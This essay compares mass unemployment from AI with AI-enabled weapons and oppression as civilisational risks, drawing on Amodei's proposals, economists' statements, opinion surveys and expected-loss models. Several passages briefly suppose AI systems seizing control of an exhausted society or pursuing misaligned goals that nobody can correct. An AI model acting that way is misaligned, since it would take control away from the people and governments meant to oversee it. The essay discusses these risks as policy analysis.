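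In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published an overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors. It lists four sources of danger: malicious use, an AI race, careless organisations and rogue AI. It mentions mass unemployment as a possible result of the race, in which companies automate to keep up with competitors and become dependent on AI.

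| List | Main groups | Where job loss appears |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Systemic risks |
| EU code of practice | Four risks that companies must assess | Not named, but companies can add it |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | Systemic, and catastrophic but recoverable |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Seven domains | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
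| Center for AI Safety | Malicious use, AI race, organisations, rogue AI | A result of the AI race |

Most lists that include job loss require no action from anyone. SB 53, the EU's four compulsory risks and OpenAI's policies determine what a company must do before it releases a model, and none of them includes job loss.

### Why Amodei leaves jobs out of release tests

Amodei makes the same distinction, though he has warned about job loss more prominently than almost anyone else in the industry. In his June 2026 essay, he proposes that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He writes that this power "must be scoped" to those four risks.

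He calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" in the same essay. In response, he proposes better statistics, incentives to keep people in work and, if necessary, long-term income support.

The difference makes sense because release tests work best when a dangerous ability is separate from the useful ones. Testers can check whether the model helps a novice get further towards making a known pathogen. If it does, the developer can train the model to refuse such requests, and nearly all its customers lose nothing. But the ability that threatens a paralegal's job is the ability to do paralegal work, which customers pay for. A request to draft a contract looks the same whether it comes from a firm that has just dismissed its paralegals or from a tenant who could never afford one.

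A test also can't show what employers will do. A model that made paralegals faster would get the same score whether or not cheaper legal work attracted enough new clients to keep all the paralegals employed.

An engineered virus could spread around the world before governments understood what had happened, so a check before an AI model is released may be the only one that helps. Even rapid job losses would give governments some time to respond, though they might waste it. Governments similarly require crash tests before a car goes on sale, but deal with traffic jams through tolls and buses, because no single car causes a jam.

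A power to block models that threaten jobs would also be extremely broad. It would cover almost any good model, so a government could use it against a company it disliked. Amodei already wants the narrower scheme to include protection against political favouritism.

None of these reasons shows that job loss is less serious. Harmful manipulation is on the EU's compulsory list, even though OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. A law could treat job loss similarly, for example by making companies report which tasks their customers automate. Anthropic already publishes some such data voluntarily. Such a law would place economic disruption among the major risks without giving anyone the power to block a model over it.

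### What the economists signed

The strongest expert support for treating economic disruption as urgent came on 13 July 2026, in a statement called "We Must Act Now". The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed by its release, and two days later the number was approaching 2,000.

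The signatories disagree about much else. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, along with the technology investor Reid Hoffman and the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Cowen had criticised Citrini Research's fictional crisis five months earlier. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Fortune (2026), and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic.

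They could agree partly because the text is short and cautious. It says that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It mentions large-scale job displacement as a possible risk and higher living standards as a possible benefit. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. It doesn't recommend any particular tax, benefit or regulation.

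John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that this asks policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied that companies have already chosen a direction for the industry, and governments would be changing it. In his view, pursuing artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

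Cochrane's point is a fair criticism of the demand to build institutions. It is a weaker criticism of the demand for research, because governments can collect better data on AI and employment without knowing which policies they will need.

The economists' statement also doesn't compare unemployment with other dangers. By contrast, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Amodei, signed a sentence in May 2023 that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The economists' signatures are good evidence that economic disruption deserves urgent attention, but they don't show that the economists would put it beside weapons.

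Signatories didn't have to expect fewer jobs, either. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The sample is tiny, and a net figure wouldn't show the damage if as many people found jobs as lost them.

### What surveys show about likelihood and severity

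AI researchers have come closer to putting economic harm beside weapons and oppression. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 of them how much concern various outcomes deserved over the next 30 years. These shares thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was appropriate:

- 73 per cent for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses
- 73 per cent for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people
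- 71 per cent for AI making economic inequality worse by benefiting some people far more than others

Concern about an outcome depends on both how likely it is and how much harm it would do, so the similar figures don't mean that the researchers thought these outcomes equally bad. Suppose a researcher thinks that worse inequality has a 90 per cent chance and an engineered pandemic a 1 per cent chance, but that the pandemic would be 90 times as bad. The expected harm is the same, so she might reasonably report the same level of concern about both.

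Opinion polls have the same problem. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults found that 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent were concerned that people would use it to cause political chaos. The poll can't show whether people consider job loss a threat to civilisation or just a likely misfortune.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts, asking about likelihood and concern separately. One question was whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years, and another was how concerned respondents were about AI leading to job loss.

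| | Expected fewer jobs | Extremely or very concerned about job loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| American adults | 64% | 56% |
| AI experts | 39% | 25% |

Some experts evidently expected fewer jobs but were not very worried about it. They may have thought the losses would be small, governments would compensate people, or a society with less work could be good. The experts also worked in the field, so they may have worried less about their own jobs than the public did.

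For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts and leaders rated 33 risks by the likely severity of their impact over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two rankings.

That is a striking change, but the phrase could cover many things besides unemployment, such as autonomous weapons or a loss of control. The survey has a separate item for unemployment and lack of economic opportunity, but that item doesn't distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by an ordinary recession. So even this survey can't show how severe its respondents think mass unemployment from AI would be.

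## Arguments for and against giving economic harm equal weight

Giving economic disruption equal weight would mean spending about as much attention and money on it as on AI-enabled weapons or oppression. How much effort a danger gets should depend on more than its severity. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, suggests asking how many people a risk affects, how strongly it affects them, how many others already work on it and how easy it is to reduce. Likelihood, speed and permanence matter too.

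### Six criteria

| Criterion | Economic disruption | AI-enabled weapons | AI-enabled oppression | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad | Years of lower income, some early deaths | Mass death | Lost liberty, with prison or death for some | Mostly evidence |
| How likely | Some disruption very likely, mass unemployment disputed | Unlikely in any one year | Weak forms exist, a permanent form is unlikely | Mostly judgement |
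| How many people | Possibly most workers in many countries | Thousands to billions | One country or many | Mostly judgement |
| How fast | Months to decades | Hours to months | Months to years | Mostly evidence |
| How reversible | Largely, if governments act | Deaths are permanent | Past regimes fell, but AI might prevent that | Both |
| How far extra effort helps | Some remedies have worked in trials | Checks on models and laboratories may help a lot | Hard to say | Both |

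The evidence about how severe harm from weapons and oppression could be comes from disasters that AI did not cause. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people, and twentieth-century dictatorships killed tens of millions. Nobody has yet used AI to do harm on either scale. The evidence on economic harm is also indirect, since it comes mainly from factory closures and recessions.

Estimates of likelihood rely most on judgement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects experts' guesses at the chance of AI doom, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The guesses range from zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5 per cent, and attribute about 3 of those 5 percentage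 points to AI. None of these figures includes the chance of an attack that kills a million people, or of a dictatorship in one country.

More facts about today's AI might not bring people much closer to agreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On both extinction and jobs, guests on opposite sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the job market will correct itself without government help, and evidence could eventually settle both questions. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for any policy response, which is a question of values.

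The last criterion, how much extra effort helps, can outweigh the others. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates the share of income a society should spend on reducing a risk by multiplying three numbers: the size of the risk, what a person would lose (about 180 years' worth of average consumption), and how well spending works. Jones supposes that 1 per cent more spending cuts the risk by a hundredth of 1 per cent of its size. For a risk of 1 per cent, the product is 1.8 per cent of income. If spending had no effect, the product would be zero, however large the risk or the loss.

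Ordinary job loss scores fairly well on this criterion. American wage insurance got people back to work sooner and more than paid for itself, whereas nobody can run a trial of ways to prevent a permanent dictatorship. But governments already spend a great deal on unemployment, and the first few people to work on a neglected danger can often achieve more than thousands of extra people working on a familiar one.

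### A harm that needs no villain

The best reason to think that economic disruption is the most likely of the three dangers is that it could happen without anyone breaking a law or wishing harm. Mass job loss requires only that AI companies succeed in making what they are trying to sell and that employers buy it, and companies that hold back lose ground to competitors. An engineered plague, by contrast, requires someone who wants to kill large numbers of people, has the skill and materials, and gets past every safeguard.

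Some economists already rank worker displacement first among AI's economic risks. In *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026), a former McKinsey partner and a former White House economist argue that it is far more consequential than a financial crisis caused by AI. Regulators learned after 2008 how to identify firms whose failure would bring down others, and could adapt those methods to AI suppliers, but they have nothing comparable for displaced workers. However, Mendonca and Baily don't compare job loss with weapons or oppression.

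The likely versions of economic disruption are mild, which weakens the argument from likelihood. Some people will almost certainly lose their jobs to AI. Unemployment above 10 per cent is much less likely, and unemployment above 25 per cent for a decade is less likely still. The other dangers have mild versions too, such as AI-assisted hacking, which is already common. In a fair comparison, between a severe slump and a severe attack, the gap in likelihood is smaller and much harder to estimate.

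### Job loss as a route to lasting powerlessness

Whittlestone's worry that people could lose control of the resources they need comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*. She describes an economy so adapted to the needs of AI systems that it stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive. For example, data centre operators might outbid farmers for water and electricity year after year, without anyone deciding that people should go hungry.

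If that is the danger, income support is at best an incomplete remedy. A basic income gives people money to live within the existing system but no say in how it develops. Whittlestone suggests asking whether people should keep certain jobs, perhaps in politics and infrastructure, so that humanity stays in control. Protecting only some jobs would be a poor way to help the unemployed, but it makes sense if the aim is to preserve human control. She also thinks the problem gets overlooked because people who work on extreme risks tend to leave questions about jobs to labour economists, and the usual proposals for displaced workers deal with income.

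One reader objected that human abilities are not a fixed list for AI to master. Nobody could program a computer 500 years ago, and nobody knew that almost everyone could learn to drive until there were cars. People using AI may discover abilities that nobody can imagine yet. That is true, but it limits the economic harm only if AI is slow to learn those abilities too.

Her argument is convincing if its assumptions hold. The weakest is that people will fail to keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. Voters and owners would have strong reasons to act before the water ran out, and a government that still answered to its voters could reserve water for farms. So job loss leads to lasting powerlessness only if something else also goes wrong, for example if the government is captured or officials no longer understand the systems they rely on.

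### Making other dangers worse

A catastrophe does its damage directly, while a risk factor makes catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. The philosopher Toby Ord uses war between great powers as an example of a risk factor, because even a war that killed few people could drive countries to build more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating against other threats.

Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic over the next 20 years, or 3 per cent if it suffers a deep slump. A 30 per cent chance of a slump then adds 0.3 percentage points to the overall risk of a pandemic. Preventing the slump would remove about an eighth of that risk, even if unemployment itself never killed anyone.

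Amodei makes a brief version of this argument when he warns that people may have to face the other dangers amid public anger and unrest. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, works it out in more detail. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, uses "polycrisis" for a set of harms that do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. He describes several ways in which they could wear down a society's ability to cope:

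- Unemployment and inequality leave many ambitious people shut out of the elite. They may try to overthrow it, with support from a resentful public, and the conflict weakens the state.
- Dealing with one harm uses up money and staff needed for others, as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich people can buy protection from many harms, so those with the most power to act may notice the problems least.
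- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is happening or what to do.

Bales thinks this could end in existential catastrophe in three ways. Power might become permanently concentrated in a few hands. Competing organisations might hand so many decisions to AI that nobody could take them back. Or an AI system that would have failed against a healthy society might seize control of a divided and exhausted one.

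International rivalry could make all of this worse. A government with millions of angry unemployed voters might rush to deploy even more AI, hoping that growth would pay for their benefits, and cut corners on safety to stay ahead of other countries doing the same.

Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. He notes in passing that harms can also offset each other. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation. Mass layoffs could have a similar effect. The Depression helped bring Hitler to power in Germany, but in the United States it led to the New Deal, which created unemployment insurance and public pensions. A slump might also slow AI development by reducing investment.

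If unemployment matters because it makes pandemics more likely, spending on disease surveillance might reduce the danger more cheaply than spending on jobs. The best reply is that a functioning state and a calm public protect against many dangers at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Restoring what people lose

The simplest reason to rank weapons above unemployment is that a government can replace lost income but can't bring anyone back to life. Some economic harm is also irreversible, since some people die early after losing their jobs, and a payment at 50 doesn't give back the career someone would have had since 30. But the argument is still good, because most people who lose a job recover much of what they lost.

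Economic growth seems to strengthen the case against equal weight, since it makes compensation more affordable. A common reply is that governments may not pay it, especially to people in other countries.

A less familiar reply is that money is worth more to people who have less of it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses a number called risk aversion to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it is 2, the middle of the three values he tries, a person's well-being is a constant minus the reciprocal of their consumption. Suppose AI cuts one person's consumption from $20,000 to $10,000 a year and raises the consumption of someone who already has $200,000. On this measure, even unlimited consumption for the richer person would offset only a tenth of the poorer person's loss.

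Growth helps a country afford compensation, but does little by itself to address the harm. A country that doubled its output without sharing the gains could be much worse off, even though its national accounts would show enormous success.

Defenders of lower weight can also point out that every past shock to employment eventually passed. But some took a generation, and all of them left plenty of work that machines couldn't do. The same reasoning would also apply to weapons and oppression, since humanity has survived every plague so far and most dictatorships have fallen. Yet few people conclude that engineered viruses and AI-equipped police are nothing to worry about. If AI could change those patterns, it could also change the pattern for jobs.

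### Blurred priorities and interested parties

Calling unemployment a danger to civilisation may take attention away from dangers that could kill everyone. Legislatures have limited time, and job training is much easier to support than rules for dangerous models. Politicians could pass a bill to subsidise retraining and tell voters they had dealt with the risks of AI.

Other critics have long made the opposite complaint. Koçak and colleagues note that some people who call for responsible development see talk of extinction as a diversion from nearer problems such as job loss and misinformation. Both groups assume that concern for one danger comes at the expense of another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with about 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about existential risk didn't make people less worried about AI's immediate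 harms. The public may therefore be able to worry about more dangers at once than critics assume, though legislators may not have time to address them all. Work on these dangers also competes less for experts than it might seem, because labour economists generally lack the skills for virology research.

Another objection is that the person giving the warning has a commercial interest in AI. Quartz described Amodei's essay as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". A chief executive who says his product could do half of all entry-level office work is also telling investors how large his market might be. If he adds that governments should look after the people it replaces, he is asking taxpayers to cover a cost his company helped create.

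The warning also hurts Anthropic's business in some ways, because it makes AI unpopular and invites new taxes on the company, such as the one Senator Sanders has proposed. Amodei has said openly that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies are gaining, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). His promise to give away most of his fortune reduces what he stands to gain, but it doesn't change the interests of Anthropic's investors.

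A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim against evidence from people who don't share those interests. Such evidence is easy to find for economic disruption, since economists with no stake in AI companies have studied the Pennsylvania layoffs and the China shock. Amodei's forecasts of how fast AI will replace people deserve more suspicion because they rest partly on what his company sees before anyone else does, which makes them harder to check.

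### An expected-loss comparison

Invented numbers can show which assumptions a ranking of dangers depends on, though they can't settle which danger is worst. Jones's figure of 180 years of average consumption comes from a standard American value of $10 million for a life. With this value, deaths and lost income can be measured in the same unit.

Suppose a country faces three possible disasters over the next 20 years:

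- A slump has a 30 per cent chance. A fifth of the people lose half their consumption for five years. With a risk aversion of 2, losing half of one's consumption for a year does as much harm as its money value would suggest for a whole year's consumption. The average loss across the population is therefore one year's consumption.
- An engineered pandemic has a 2 per cent chance. It kills 5 per cent of the people, so the average loss is 9 years' consumption.
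- A permanent loss of self-government has a 0.5 per cent chance. It makes life a tenth less valuable for everyone, so people now alive lose an average of 18 years' consumption, spread over the 40 years they have left.

Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss per person. The table shows this as a percentage of one year's consumption, with one assumption changed at a time.

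| Assumptions | Slump | Pandemic | Lost self-government |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As above | **30** | 18 | 9 |
| Slump has a 10% chance | 10 | **18** | 9 |
| Slump lasts 20 years | **120** | 18 | 9 |
| Government replaces 80% of lost income | 3 | **18** | 9 |
| Pandemic has a 5% chance | 30 | **45** | 9 |
| Self-government lost for 200 years, all years count equally | 30 | 18 | **45** |
| The same, but each year counts 1% less than the one before | **29** | 18 | 19 |

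The slump ranks first under the opening assumptions because it is 15 times as likely as the pandemic. Policy affects this ranking as much as the technology does, since the slump loses first place if its probability drops below 18 per cent or if the government compensates people well. Replacing 80 per cent of the lost income removes almost 90 per cent of the harm, because the first dollars matter most to someone who has lost a lot.

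The value placed on future generations matters even more. If they count as much as people alive today, the harm from lost self-government exceeds that of the pandemic after 80 years and that of the slump after 133. If each year counts 1 per cent less than the one before, it never exceeds that of the slump.

Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another 10,000 years, with every year counting equally, and that such a pandemic has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. The pandemic's score would rise from 18 to about 920. A loss of self-government that lasted the whole 10,000 years would score 2,250, and the slump would still score 30. Someone who gives full weight to the distant future therefore has little reason to worry about a temporary slump for its own sake.

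That person might still worry about a slump as a risk factor. If it raised the chance of losing self-government by one percentage point, and the loss lasted 10,000 years, this would add 1,350 to the slump's score of 30. The guide for economists similarly suggests that people who can't decide how much future generations should count could work on a problem that matters either way. Its example is unemployment, which causes suffering now and might also help bring about a stable totalitarian regime.

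The example leaves out deaths caused by layoffs and the gains to people who profit from AI. It also assumes that the three disasters are independent until the last step, which is wrong if the polycrisis argument is right.

### What economists' models of doom leave out

Economists have compared AI's economic effects with extinction more formally, but they have mostly studied the gains. Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept if AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The answer is 35 per cent with a risk aversion close to 1, 4.9 per cent at 2, and 1.9 per cent at 3. It falls steeply because extra consumption is worth less the more people already consume, so someone who is already comfortable gains little from becoming ten times richer and has a good life to lose.

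Medical progress greatly changes the acceptable risk. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would be 29 per cent at a risk aversion of 2, since longer lives and extinction both concern years of life. Giving more weight to the future then makes society more willing to accept that risk, because more generations would enjoy the longer lives.

Growiec and Prettner break the path to doom into steps. AI must become better than people at all economically valuable work, and it must take over the most important decisions. Doom then follows if its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or if they are good at first but later go wrong and nobody can correct them. If each of these four conditions has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of doom is about 19 per cent.

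They then calculate how much risk of immediate extinction society should accept in exchange for growth of 30 per cent a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, their answer is 0.28 per cent. It would be 45 per cent with a risk aversion of 1, and about one in 87,000 with a risk aversion of 2.

Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk of 0.28 per cent depends on an implausible value of life. Their published results fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the minimum at which life is worth living. For an American, that minimum would be about a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, whereas Jones puts it at six, based on the values American policymakers use. With Jones's figure, Growiec and Prettner's formulas would give an acceptable risk of about 16 per cent.

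Even the higher figure implies that extinction is far worse than an ordinary economic loss. In the earlier example, each person loses an average of one year's consumption in the slump, and extinction would be equivalent to losing 180 years' consumption. A slump that was certain to happen would be about as bad as a 0.6 per cent chance of extinction, counting only people alive today.

But neither model can rank mass unemployment, because neither includes unemployment. Both track average or total consumption, so an economy in which a thousand owners received all the income would look the same as one in which everyone received an equal share. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out aversion to inequality, and that many people could fare badly even under aligned AI.

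Their definition of doom is more useful here because it includes permanent disempowerment. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think competition could lead firms to hand decisions to AI, so an economic process could end in the worst category of outcome.

### Whether extreme disruption is a kind of oppression

A middle position would distinguish two kinds of economic disruption. Ordinary disruption, in which people lose income but can still vote for a government that will help them, would rank below weapons and oppression. Extreme disruption, in which a few owners control policy and nobody can remove them, would count as a kind of oppression.

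This fits most of the criteria. Extreme economic harm is less likely than ordinary disruption but harder to repair, and it might be permanent. This also fits the expected-loss example, where the duration of a harm mattered more than whether its cause was economic. Whether rulers used soldiers or campaign donations may make little difference to a citizen who has lost all influence over the government.

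Some people would argue against equal weight because a dictator imprisons critics, whereas a society run by rich owners might leave everyone else comfortable and free to complain. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues, however, that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. People who lived on payments they had no way to insist on would be in a similar position. But it would be odd to treat a kind master and a cruel one as equally bad, so this extreme form of economic harm deserves the same rank as oppression only if there is a real chance that the owners would abuse their power.

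A more awkward objection is that the extreme form of economic harm might already be on the list of civilisational risks. Control by owners who relied on AI surveillance and robot police would count as a seizure of power, and counting it again as economic disruption would double its weight. The separate economic risk would then be control through money alone, with elections still running and the police still answering to the courts. That is less frightening than a police state and easier to reverse, but it is also more likely and could lead to one.

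The boundary between the two forms is also hard to see while the change is happening. The wealthy can gain influence over policy for decades before anyone can say that self-government has ended, and by then it may be too late to object. A possible test is whether a clear majority that wants to tax the owners of AI can still get a law passed and enforced. If such majorities kept winning elections but couldn't get their policies carried out, economic disruption would have started to turn into oppression, regardless of the unemployment rate.
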